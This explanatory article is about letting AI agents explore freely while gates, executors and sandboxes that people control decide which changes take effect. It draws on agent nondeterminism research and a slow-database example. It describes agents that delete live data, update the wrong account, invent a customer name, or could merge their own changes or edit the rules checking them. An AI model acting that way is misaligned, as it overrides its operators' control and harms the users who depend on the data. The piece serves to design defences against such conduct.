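# Letting AI agents explore freely while controlling what they execute

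## What does it mean to separate exploration from execution?

Separating exploration from execution means letting an AI agent investigate a problem and draft changes without restriction, while ordinary software, following rules that people wrote, controls which changes take effect. An agent here is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing and calling tools over several steps. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and maintain servers, where one wrong command can permanently destroy data. Most parts of the approach are old. Operating systems have long kept ordinary programs from accessing the hardware directly, and many software teams want a second person to review a change before it reaches a system that customers use. But the changes now come from a language model, and engineers cannot learn what it will do next by reading its code, as they can with a conventional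 program.

### The agent loop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is ordinary software that the model can request by name, such as a web search, a command line or a function that reads a database's settings.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. A surrounding program, the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the requested call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user message can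 lead to hundreds of tool calls. Because the prompt includes the results of earlier calls, what the agent does next depends on what it has found so far.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which programmers fix the sequence of steps in code beforehand, from agents, in which the model directs the sequence. Workflows are more predictable, while agents suit problems where nobody can list the steps in advance. Separating exploration from execution amounts to using an agent to investigate and a workflow to make changes.

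The split is possible because the model by itself changes nothing. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model only emits a structured request naming a tool and its arguments, and other code runs the operation. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, likewise note that a language model in isolation has no side effects and no notion of an action. Ordinary software therefore already stands between every request and its effect. In deployed agents, Li and colleagues write, that software by default runs whatever the model outputs with the full authority of the user who started the agent, although approval prompts and sandboxes can narrow that authority from outside.

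### Why the next step is a matter of chance

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through a small example with a vocabulary of only four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software draws one word at random in those proportions, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure. The probabilities come from raw scores, one for each token. If u_i is the score of token i, and τ is a setting called the temperature, then

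p_i = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

A temperature of 1 gives the probabilities above. At 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 to 0.95. As the temperature approaches zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same model given exactly the same text produces the same continuation. Jurafsky and Martin explain that developers usually avoid running large models this way because the output becomes generic and repetitive.

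A tool request is text too, so the same kind of draw decides whether the next request resizes a database or deletes it. Small uncertainties add up over a run. If the most likely action had a 90% chance at each of ten steps, only about 35% of runs would take it every time (0.9 to the tenth power). Lowering the temperature makes the model pick the most likely actions more often, but that doesn't help when the most likely plan is bad, and a new log line in the prompt or a new model version can still shift the probabilities. Pirch and colleagues observe that the same skill (written how-to instructions that a user installs in an agent) can lead to different tool calls depending on the context, the model and the task.

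### Side effects

*ReAct* (2022), an early description of a model that alternates reasoning with acting, separates "thoughts", which don't affect the outside world, from actions, which interact with it. For controlling an agent, it is more useful to separate steps that have side effects from steps that don't. A side effect is a change outside the agent's own working space. Reading a log or drafting a configuration file in a scratch folder normally has no side effects, while sending an email, updating a customer's record or deleting a database does.

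The line between exploration and execution is sometimes a little blurred. A heavy read-only query can slow the database it inspects, and a web request can leak confidential data in its URL. Still, the two deserve different treatment because an engineer can discard a bad draft without harm but cannot unsend an email.

### A slow database

Suppose a team runs a database that managers use for sales reports. The reports have become slow, so the team asks an agent to speed up the database. The agent reads the monitoring data and finds that the machine is short of memory.

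Plan A resizes the database in place, moving it to a larger machine with all its data, perhaps with a short restart. Plan B deletes the database and recreates it on a larger machine from the latest snapshot, a stored copy of its contents at one moment. If the snapshot dates from 02:00 and the agent acts at 14:00, the database loses twelve hours of entries, and nobody can run a report until the restore finishes.

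Either plan makes the database fast. Someone who judged only by response time, which is all the team asked for, would call both plans successful.

### From exploration to a live change

In the separated design, the agent goes through five steps. Credentials, in the last column, are the passwords, keys and tokens that let software act on a system.

| Step | What happens to the slow database | Who decides | Who holds the credentials |
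|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | The agent reads the monitoring data and tries repairs on a copy | The agent | The agent has read-only access to live systems, or none |
| Propose | The agent submits a plan: an ordered list of actions with their arguments | The agent | The agent still has nothing that can write |
| Check | Software compares the plan with written rules, and a colleague may review it | The people who wrote the rules, and the reviewer | The checking software needs read access at most |
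| Execute | The executor, an ordinary program, carries out the approved actions | Nobody decides afresh; the executor follows the approved plan or stops | The executor alone can write |
| Observe | Monitoring software records speed, errors and missing data | The team, directly or through limits it set earlier, decides whether to keep the change | Monitoring has read access; any reversal goes back through the executor |

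A gate is a point where a proposal waits until a stated check has passed. After the last step, the agent may read the outcome and try again, but a second attempt is a new proposal and must pass through the gates again.

In *The Deterministic/Probabilistic Boundary*, Meppiel (2025–2026) uses an example agent to show the risk of giving an agent write credentials. The agent reads bug reports from an inbox and has a token to file them as issues on GitHub, a site where teams keep their code and track known problems. The model makes up a customer's name, the agent files the issue without a check, and an engineer gets called out over a complaint that no customer made. In the repaired version, the agent produces a structured draft, ordinary code looks the customer up in the customer table, and only that code has the token. Meppiel calls this the strong form of supervised execution. In the weak form,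 the prompt tells the agent to plan and verify, and the agent keeps the token. Meppiel accepts the weak form on a developer's own laptop, where the developer is watching and can revert a file.

An O'Reilly article on agents that trade in financial markets goes further and proposes denying the agent credentials even for reading. The runtime, the software around the agent, would fetch the data and give the agent a fixed copy. Because the copy ages while the model works, the runtime would compare it with the live state immediately before execution and abort if, say, the price had moved by more than 2% or the copy was over 30 seconds old. For the database, the executor would recheck the machine's size and whether a colleague had already started a repair. It would also need to recognise repeated requests, because a lost connection can hide that an action succeeded. The article's runtime gives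 each action a key computed from the decision, the step and the arguments, and treats a second request with the same key as a duplicate.

Besides helping to control credentials, moving execution out of the agent's free-running loop can help it complete more tasks. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) points out that an agent may depart from its plan or faithfully follow a poor one. Compared with a baseline that combined a written plan with the ordinary ReAct loop, handing each plan to an executor built for that type of plan raised task success from 0.48 to 0.92 on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game) and from 0.36 to 0.44 on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs). These figures measure completed tasks, not prevented damage, and a reliable executor would also carry out a harmful plan. The models also did not reliably pick the best type of plan.

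A better model would probably choose plan A more often. Meppiel argues that better prompts and models reduce the number of errors, while a gate limits the damage from each one that remains. The O'Reilly article adds that a more intelligent model still can't repair a dropped connection. Both are practitioners' arguments from design, without measurements behind them, but the logic is hard to fault where a single error could do great damage. The O'Reilly article also acknowledges that this approach slows responses, lowers throughput and requires a strict format for every proposal. It considers this overhead unjustified for simple summarising but acceptable for systems that move money or run infrastructure.

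### What the design borrows from software teams

Software teams already have a routine for letting many people propose changes to one system. Version control stores every version of the files and records who changed what, so a team can compare versions and return to an earlier one. A pull request is a proposed change that stays separate from the main version while others inspect it and comment, until someone merges or rejects it. Automated tests, which run the changed code and check that it still behaves as expected, usually run on each pull request before a person reads it. Anthropic recommends that coding agents' work go through both automated tests to verify that the code functions and human review to judge whether it fits the wider system.

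Infrastructure as code extends the routine from programs to servers, networks and databases. The team describes these in text files, and a tool creates or changes the real ones to match. The size of the reporting database is a line in one of those files, so anyone who wants a larger machine edits that line, and a colleague can read the edit in a pull request before the tool changes the database.

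Separation of duties is a principle older than computing. In bookkeeping, the clerk who prepares a payment may not also approve it, so that one dishonest or careless person can't complete a payment alone. In software, the same rule means that whoever proposes a sensitive change may not approve it. An agent that could merge its own pull request, or edit the rules that check its plans, would break this rule even if proposal and approval were recorded as separate steps.

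Meppiel combines these practices by treating the agent like a junior engineer, who drafts a pull request but relies on tests, reviewers and merging software to turn it into a change.

### The comparison with an operating system

The kernel is the core program of an operating system and controls the disk, memory and network. To write a file, an ordinary program sends the kernel a request, called a system call, and the kernel checks the program's permissions and then either writes the file or refuses. O'Reilly's article models its runtime on this arrangement. Pirch and colleagues map the language model to an untrusted user, tools to system calls, and the software around the model to the kernel. They treat the model as untrusted because others can deceive it, much as a phishing email deceives a person, and an operating system should stay secure even when its users are deceived.

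Li and colleagues instead compare the whole agent to an operating system, with the model as its processor, and argue that it lacks most of the protections real operating systems have. But both groups agree that the check must sit outside the model. Rules written into a prompt meet none of the three classic requirements that Li and colleagues apply to such a check: nothing can bypass it, nothing can tamper with it, and someone can verify that it works.

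The comparison with operating systems has limits. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) stresses the difference in predictability. An operating system schedules programs whose behaviour follows from fixed code, whereas an agent may behave differently when run twice under the same conditions. Tools are also defined less precisely than system calls, because a description of a tool's parameters doesn't specify what the tool will return or when.

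A larger gap is that a kernel checks whether a program has permission to delete a file, not whether deleting it is a good idea. In an example from Angie Jones of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a customer asks for a new shipping address on account 123, but a typo in the support ticket leads the agent to update account 132. The customer database reports success because the agent has permission to edit accounts. Jones proposes a much narrower permission that allows one address change on account 123 and then expires. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes a kernel for agents that guards meaning as well as permissions and routes every interaction through a single enforced boundary. Such a boundary can still enforce only the conditions that someone has thought to write down.

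Jones's remedy works because the customer named the account. The team with the slow database named only a result and did not indicate whether deletion was acceptable. Restoring from snapshots is routine, so the executor may well have permission to delete databases. If it does, a gate that checks only authority will approve both plan A and plan B. To stop plan B, the gate must also check whether anyone has written to the database since 02:00 and who is using it now.

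## Why does the same goal lead to different plans?

Suppose the team asks its agent on Monday to speed up the reporting database, and the agent proposes plan A, the resize. On Tuesday the team sends the same request, and the agent proposes plan B, the deletion and restore. Such plan variation has five main causes, and the operator (the team that runs the agent) controls only some of them.

| Cause | What differs on Tuesday | What the operator controls |
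|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The software draws a different token from the same probabilities | The temperature and the random seed, where the provider offers them |
| Numerical differences | A busier server rounds its sums differently, which shifts the probabilities slightly | Little on a shared service, more on the operator's own servers |
| Changed context | The agent retrieves another document, or finds the database in another state | Documents, memory and tool descriptions, but not outside websites or every change in the live system |
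| Underspecified goal | Perhaps nothing, since both plans satisfy the request | The wording of the goal |
| New model or system prompt | The same request now produces different probabilities | The system prompt, and the model version if the provider lets customers fix it |

### One token can change an action

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent handling a disputed refund. The agent samples its next token, which determines which of four actions it takes: look up the order (probability 0.637), escalate the case to a person (0.202), ask a clarifying question (0.142) or deny the request (0.019). Although looking up the order is by far the most likely action, two independent runs make the same choice only about 47% of the time (the sum of the four squared probabilities). At a temperature of 0.5, they agree about 76% of the time.

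Small uncertainties add up for agreement between runs too. If an agent makes ten independent choices, and a second run repeats each of them with probability 0.95, then the second run repeats all ten with probability

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

so about four runs in ten differ somewhere. With fifty choices, only about 8% of runs would match throughout. An agent's choices aren't really independent, because each result goes into the next prompt. The arithmetic still holds if 0.95 is the chance of another match after an unbroken series of matches. After the first mismatch, though, the second run reads different results and may move far from the first.

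The random draws are repeatable in principle because they come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose output is determined entirely by a starting number called the seed. Running the same model with the same seed, prompt and arithmetic produces the same text. Hydari and Iqbal note that some commercial services accept a seed but promise only to try to reproduce the output, because the underlying systems can change.

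### Temperature zero on a shared server

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, which in theory should make every run identical. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers, as reported in its 2025 article *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

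The differences begin with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab found that the order varies mainly because servers group requests from many customers into batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions. A common explanation is that the many cores in graphics chips finish their work in an unpredictable order, but a model's calculation repeats exactly when the server processes the same set of requests. One customer's answer therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost tied, that slight difference decides which one ranks first.

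Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affects the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers then matched. However, deterministic routines are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. The slowdown may be greater on shared services. In *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed deterministic output forced ten others to use the slower routines too, and throughput fell by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) reports a loss of up to 74% and proposes a method with less overhead, based on scheduling and padding.

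Besides batching, prefix caching can also cause numerical differences. With prefix caching, a server reuses stored calculations for the beginning of a prompt. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines this with requests sent one at a time, so that no other customer's request can interfere. The reuse changes how many tokens the server processes in one pass, which changes the arithmetic. This matters for agents because each turn usually begins with the same text as the turn before.

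Setting the temperature to zero has only a modest practical effect on agents. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three coding models in two harnesses and at two temperatures, ten times each on the 500 software repairs of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 runs in total. For DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first differing token moved from 5 at temperature 1.0 to 56 at zero, which is still very early in a run. The share of tasks solved varied between repetitions about as much at zero as at 1.0. Some operators can't use this setting at all. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can't choose a temperature for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

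### The agent reads something different

Hydari and Iqbal describe what an agent has available at round r of its loop as a state with five parts:

S_r = (G, C_r, M_r, Tools_r, E_r)

G is the goal, C the conversation so far, M the memory and retrieved documents, Tools the available tools, and E the environment, which includes files, databases and the clock. When a team repeats a request, only G is sure to stay the same.

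On Monday, a search of the company's documents might return a guide to resizing, and on Tuesday a migration guide that recommends rebuilding from a snapshot. A note in the agent's memory or a reworded tool description could also change the agent's choice. The live system changes too. If the cloud provider has no larger machine free on Tuesday, the resize fails, and an agent that keeps trying may eventually resort to deletion. The team can save the documents, memory and tool list and replay them later, but fixing the random seed doesn't keep a web page or a database row from changing.

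Rabanser and colleagues tested how well 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, cope with small changes of this kind. The tasks came from a customer-service simulation and a set of general assistant problems. Most models coped well with renamed fields, new date formats and failing tools, though the tests covered only some of the changes that agents meet in practice. Many did worse when the same instruction was worded differently, as when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Someone who rephrases a request may therefore get a different plan without intending to.

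Some of this variation is desirable. If Tuesday's monitoring data show that a badly written query is slowing the reports, and the machine has plenty of memory, the agent should propose something other than a larger machine.

### The goal leaves the choice open

Since the team asked only for speed, both plans are valid answers. A vague goal leaves several plans plausible, and a random draw or a stray document can then decide between them. Vagueness alone doesn't cause the variation, because a fully deterministic agent would give the same answer to a vague request every time. "Speed up the reports without losing any entries" would rule out restoring the 02:00 snapshot at 14:00, and the team could also limit how long the database may be offline. The wording of the goal is the only cause the operator fully controls, although few people can list every condition they care about in advance.

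### How similar are repeated plans?

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how similarly an agent acts across runs when its instructions and tools stay the same. Yagubyan wrote 19 tasks that covered retrieving data, scheduling meetings, calculating, combining several tools, and handling deliberately vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." Six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B) attempted each task ten times at temperature 1.0, producing 1,140 traces, or records of tool calls. The ten tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same input, so any difference between runs came from the model or the service behind it.

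The main measure is tool-sequence similarity. It compares the names of the tools in two runs, in order, and ignores their arguments:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer sequence)

The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other. Yagubyan averaged the similarity over all pairs of runs in a set.

Take Monday's and Tuesday's plans for the database:

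- Monday: read, snapshot, resize, test
- Tuesday: read, snapshot, delete, create, test

Replacing "resize" with "delete" and inserting "create" turns the first sequence into the second, so the edit distance is 2. The longer sequence has five steps, so the similarity is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

The similarity score measures only how much two plans differ, not whether the difference is dangerous. A third run might read two more measurements than Monday's and test once more at the end. It needs three insertions and has seven steps, so its similarity to Monday's plan is 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57. This run is harmless, but it scores as less similar to Monday's plan than the run that deletes the database.

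The agents in Yagubyan's study mostly used the same tools in the same order but varied more in the arguments they gave them. Mean tool-sequence similarity was 0.87, while argument consistency was 0.69. For two calls at the same position in their runs, argument consistency is the number of identical name-and-value pairs divided by the number of distinct pairs across both calls.

Vague requests lowered both measures. Argument consistency was 0.52 on vague tasks and 0.72 on the others, while sequence similarity was 0.79 on vague tasks and 0.89 on the others. Yagubyan concludes that clarifying a task improves consistency more than switching models does. The argument data fit that conclusion, since the models didn't differ significantly on that measure. The tool sequence data fit it less well, because the gap between the most consistent model (GPT-4.1-mini, 0.92) and the least consistent (Llama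 3.3 70B, 0.71) was about twice the gap between clear and vague tasks.

When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. Yagubyan suggests comparing the first two tool calls of each new run with those of a reference run, as an alarm that takes little computation. That alarm would not go off for the reporting database, because Monday's and Tuesday's plans both start with "read, snapshot" and the deletion comes third.

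Similarity also correlated with success. Yagubyan scored every trace and split the combinations of model and task at the median similarity. The more consistent half achieved 90.2% correctness and the less consistent half 61.2%. This doesn't establish that consistency causes success, because a hard or vague task can lower both. The scoring also counts a run as wrong when it omits a required tool, so a missing tool lowers correctness and usually similarity as well.

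The study has other limits. It tested older models, most tasks need only a few tool calls, and each category contains three or four tasks. Yagubyan used one temperature and one system prompt, and acknowledges that agents might be less consistent with real tools, whose outputs change, than with simulated ones. The study has one author, who has published the code and traces so that others can check the result.

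### Are different arguments harmless?

Yagubyan found no significant correlation between argument consistency and correctness (r = 0.12) and calls the variation in arguments "benign". That is plausible for the tasks in the study, since searches for "Alice" and "alice" find the same contact, and two differently worded emails can deliver the same message.

The claim doesn't carry over to infrastructure, because the measure gives every argument the same weight. Suppose a resize call has four arguments: the database's name, the new size, the restart time and a comment. If two runs differ only in the comment, they share three of five distinct argument-value pairs, so their argument consistency is 0.6. It is also 0.6 if they differ only in the name, even when one run resizes the test database and the other resizes production. An average over many such calls can't detect the one that matters. None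 of Yagubyan's ten tools could delete anything, and the scoring checked arguments against loose patterns, such as whether an email went to an address beginning with "alice" and mentioned "3pm".

Argument consistency also mixes differences in arguments with differences in the sequence of calls, as Yagubyan concedes. It compares calls by position, so one extra step early in a run misaligns every later call. A weak correlation from this measure is therefore little evidence that arguments don't matter.

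Bjarnason and colleagues give direct evidence that the same goal can lead to different plans. In two runs at temperature zero, a model had to add a method to a class in Django, a widely used web framework. The reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". Both used the same command-line tool to run a text search, but one searched a single file and the other a whole directory. The first run later inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed, while the second found the right place and succeeded. A measure that compares only tool names would have scored that first call as a perfect match. In a shorter example from Hydari and Iqbal, a query for customers whose status is "active" and a query for those whose status is "active" or "pending" differ by a few characters but return different sets of customers.

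For the reporting database, a single tool argument can determine whether the data survive. Suppose the "snapshot" tool can either take a new snapshot or select an existing one. Two runs can then use the same sequence of tools as Tuesday's run, with a similarity of 1.0, but lose different amounts of data. The run that takes a new snapshot loses only what people enter between the snapshot and the deletion, while the run that selects the 02:00 snapshot loses twelve hours of entries.

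### Newer measures of consistency

Researchers have since tried to capture more of what differs between runs. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) proposes several scores, including one for whether runs start with the same type of action, one for whether they use the same set of action types in any order, and one based on edit distance. The choice of score matters because one that ignores order can't distinguish a run that takes a snapshot of a database and then deletes it from a run that deletes the database and then tries to take a snapshot.

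Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and found that agents chose similar types of action across runs, but the order of those actions varied much more. Whether an agent succeeded on a given task also changed from run to run, and consistency barely improved across two years of model releases, even though accuracy rose. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem, so their runs can differ more.

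Recursive semantic divergence, a measure from Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, compares the meaning of actions instead of their names. For two runs from the same state s, with actions a_t and a'_t at step t, it is the expected value

U(s, s) = E[ Σ_t γ^t · d(a_t, a'_t) ]

A language classifier sets d to 0 if the two actions are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relation is unclear. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight.

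With γ = 0.9 and steps counted from zero, the first two steps add nothing because Monday's and Tuesday's plans agree on them. If the classifier labels "resize" and "delete" contradictory, the third step adds 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. If it labels the relation between "test" and "create" unclear, the fourth adds 0.9³ × 0.5 ≈ 0.36. Tuesday's last step has no counterpart in Monday's plan, so this pair contributes about 1.17 to the average. Abichandani and colleagues prove that a low average means the next action is fairly settled, with at least 80% of the probability on one group of equivalent actions when U = 0.1. The discount is awkward for controlling side effects because agents tend to read first and change things later, so it gives the riskiest steps the least weight.

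The researchers also used the measure as a reward to train small Qwen models. Run-to-run variation in how quickly the agents progressed fell in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 50.5%. The experiments were small, with eight test tasks and eight runs per task for the main models. In the retrained 7-billion-parameter model, the divergence itself fell from 0.672 to 0.317 on one benchmark but barely changed on the other, a harder customer-service simulation (0.873 before, 0.875 after).

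Few measurements exist for the newest models, and they cover results more than plans. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents reconstruct circuits by experimenting on the circuits' pins, and they attempt each of the 18 tasks in two independent runs. Without guidance about a circuit's function, GPT-6 Astra passed both runs on 27.8% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on 33.3%. Scores on the same task differed between runs by an average of 15.4 points for GPT-6 Astra and 16.0 points for Claude Opus 5.5. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max had small gaps only because they scored near zero in both runs.

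An agent can be perfectly consistent while failing in the same way, or deleting the database, every time. *GraphACM* (2026), which proposes another consistency measure, explicitly warns against authorising consequential actions on the basis of high consistency alone.

### What changes with a new model or system prompt

Yagubyan's figure of 0.87 compares runs of the same model, so it doesn't measure whether two models choose the same plan. An old model might resize the database in all ten runs and its successor delete it in all ten, yet each would score 1.0. A provider can also update the model behind a service, as Hydari and Iqbal note, so the model may change at a time the operator didn't choose.

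Bjarnason and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview, a version of the same model trained further for coding. In the harness used for that training, DeepSWE-preview solved more tasks than the original when each model ran at its recommended temperature (34.4% against 23.9%), but fewer at temperature zero (19.2% against 22.3%).

Averages can also hide damage to a single task. In the one combination where the training by Abichandani and colleagues increased variation, average progress across the test tasks rose from 0.309 to 0.349, but progress on one of those tasks fell from 0.375 to 0.125. A company that depended on that task would be worse off despite the higher average. Both comparisons measure success rather than the plans themselves.

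Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness sends with every request, requires no retraining and can affect every run at once. Bjarnason and colleagues compared two harnesses that differed in instructions, tools and other details, so their results don't isolate the prompt's effect. Devstral-2, another of their models, solved 63.5% of the tasks in one harness and 34.9% in the other. Changing the software around a model can therefore affect results as much as changing the model, and the operator can usually decide when that software changes.

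### Variation worth keeping

For some models, reducing variation can lower performance on coding tasks. In the simpler of the two harnesses, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1.0 but only 20.4% at temperature 0, while temperature made no significant difference for Devstral-2. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes further and argues against deterministic inference in general, on the ground that variability is essential to what language models can do.

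In the other harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average single attempt. With five attempts per task, at least one succeeded on 52.9% of the tasks, but all five succeeded on only 15.5%. This variation helps a team that can try five times and keep the best result, but it is a problem when every attempt acts directly on a live system, because then all five need to succeed.

The team can benefit from different plans only if it can recognise a good attempt, for example with automated tests like those in SWE-bench Verified, and if failed attempts have no lasting effects. Trying five different repairs on a copy of the reporting database takes some computing time but may produce a faster query that makes the larger machine unnecessary. If the agent tries them on the live database, one attempt may delete it and make the remaining repairs impossible.

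## Where can an agent explore without changing live systems?

An agent can try out different plans in an exploration environment, where it can read, experiment and fail without changing live systems. Such an environment has to provide what *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls state safety and data safety. State safety means the agent's experiments don't damage the systems people depend on. Data safety means information doesn't end up where it shouldn't. A copy of a customer database provides state safety, because the agent can delete every row in it without harming anyone. But the agent can still read every customer's address and send it to an outside website.

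Teams can combine several kinds of protection:

| Means | What the agent can do | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only credentials | Inspect live systems | The data and settings that the credentials cover | Confidential data, and the speed of the systems it queries |
| Code branch or working copy | Edit files and run tests | The main version of the code | Any database or service that the tests contact |
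| Disposable test environment | Install software, run commands, break the machine | The computer underneath, and later runs | Whatever the network lets it reach |
| Database copy or branch | Change tables and delete rows | The live rows | Private data in the copy |
| Simulated tool | Call an imitation of, say, an email service | The real service and its users | The agent's conclusions, if the imitation is wrong |
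| Dry run | See what a change would do | The system that the change would affect | Anything that happens only when the change really runs |

A code branch is a separate line of versions in version control, and a working copy is a folder with the files of one branch. Both protect only files. A test in the working copy that connects to the live database can still delete rows there. HashiCorp, which makes the infrastructure-as-code tool Terraform, recommends confining an agent to code branches and a sandbox and giving it no cloud credentials.

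A dry run computes a change and reports it without making it. Terraform, for instance, can list what it would create, alter or delete. For plan B, the list would include the deletion of the reporting database, so a reader could spot the danger before anyone made a copy. The list would not show how many entries would disappear or how long the restore would take. Engineers also need to know which commands are dry runs. In the PostgreSQL database, putting EXPLAIN before a delete command shows how the database would carry it out, but EXPLAIN ANALYZE deletes the rows.

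### Trying both plans on a copy

Suppose the team makes two identical copies of the reporting database at 14:00, each with a tenth of the live rows, and gives the agent a matching tenth of the 02:00 snapshot. A script requests a report from each copy every second and compares the rows before and after. The agent tries plan A on one copy and plan B on the other, with these invented results:

| Measured on the copy | Plan A: resize | Plan B: delete and restore |
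|---|---|---|
| Time per report afterwards | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Duration | 4 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Downtime | 1 minute | 12 minutes |
| Lost rows | 0 | 480 |

The plans still tie on speed, but the agent now has good reasons to propose plan A, and a reviewer can check them.

The trial reveals the lost rows only because the copies include the entries made since 02:00. Restoring the 02:00 snapshot would have been the easiest way to make a copy, but that copy would have contained nothing newer, so plan B would have restored exactly what it had deleted and appeared to lose nothing. Similarly, nobody would have noticed the downtime if the script had not kept requesting reports.

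It also matters that a script did the measuring. HashiCorp warns that an agent's own testing and retrying improve its work but are not a control, because a wrong change can still pass the checks the agent chose.

### Databases that can branch

Making a full copy of a large database for every attempt takes time and storage. Some databases offer copy-on-write branches instead. A new branch initially shares its parent's stored data, and the database copies a piece of data only when it changes.

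*Zeta-Lite* (2026), which describes a small database that runs inside a web browser, lists the options agents have when they can't use branches. They can save and restore the whole database, which is slow. They can work in a scratch table and transfer the results by hand, which is error-prone and doesn't cover changes to table structure. Or they can keep their own log of how to undo each change. With a branch, an agent can experiment and then either drop the branch or merge its changes into the main database. It can also move a long experiment onto the latest data without starting again (rebasing).

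Merging a branch into a live database is itself a live change, so the agent has to submit it as a proposal.

More attempts can produce better answers. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) tested two small models, now old, on answering questions by writing database queries. Their success rate rose by 14–70% as they made more attempts or took more steps.

*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current databases can support large numbers of attempts, using five workloads written to imitate agents. In the software development workload, for example, an agent might add a loyalty tier to each customer's record. It makes one branch with an empty column for the tier, then a second branch from the first, where it fills the column. If tests show that almost everyone is in the lowest tier, it returns to the first branch and tries other thresholds.

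None of the six systems completed all five workloads within two hours. Neon and Dolt, which the researchers examined most closely, got this far:

| Workload | Steps required | Completed by Neon | Completed by Dolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 100 | 25 | All |
| Reproducing a failure | 10 | All | All |
| Data cleaning | 200 | 26 | All |
| Tree search over possible plans | 1,000 | 33 | 170 |
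| Simulating many possible futures | 1,000 | 348 | Unknown |

Neon gives each branch its own computing resources. Queries stay fast, but creating a branch took 25 times as long as on Dolt, and switching to one took 1,500 times as long. Neon's hosted service also allowed at most 20 active branches. Dolt keeps all branches on one server and creates them almost instantly, but its reads were up to 4,000 times slower than Neon's as branches and changes accumulated. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers used Neon's hosted service over a network but ran Dolt on a machine they rented and managed.

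These limits affect agents that try hundreds of variants. The team with the slow database needs only two branches, which either system could provide. It should be careful with the fast cloning built into PostgreSQL 18, though. Ang and colleagues note in *BranchBench* that this method requires closing every connection to the source database, so making the copy would interrupt the managers' reports.

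### Copying more than the database

An agent's experiment often involves files, running programs and a database. In an example from *Agentic Data Environments*, an agent uses a Python program connected to a database to try out different table structures. A branch has to capture both the program and the database at the same moment. If the team branches only the database, the program keeps outdated information about the tables, and if the team branches only the program, the trial changes go into the shared database.

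The same researchers built a tool that saves the state of a whole environment. It saved files alone in 66 milliseconds, whatever their size, while saving 2 gigabytes with containers (isolated packages of a program and its files) took 11.21 seconds. Saving 1 gigabyte of files and memory took 1.46 seconds with their tool and 8.84 seconds with an existing one. They describe these results as preliminary.

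Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, deal with attempts that run side by side. They point out that existing agent software relies on makeshift methods such as temporary folders, and that saving individual files misses changes made by commands, such as installing a package. Their file system creates an isolated working copy in under 350 microseconds and applies a small set of changes in under a millisecond. By default, the system keeps the first attempt that succeeds and invalidates the others. This avoids merging, but the outcome then depends heavily on how success is defined. If the test measured only the speed of reports, the system would keep plan B whenever it finished first.

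A team can't branch a service that belongs to another company. Ang and colleagues suggest that the company could offer a versioned interface, or that the team could approximate the service by replaying recorded responses or using a model to predict them. For example, a simulated email tool can record each message and return "sent" without delivering it.

### A narrow exit: GitHub's agentic workflows

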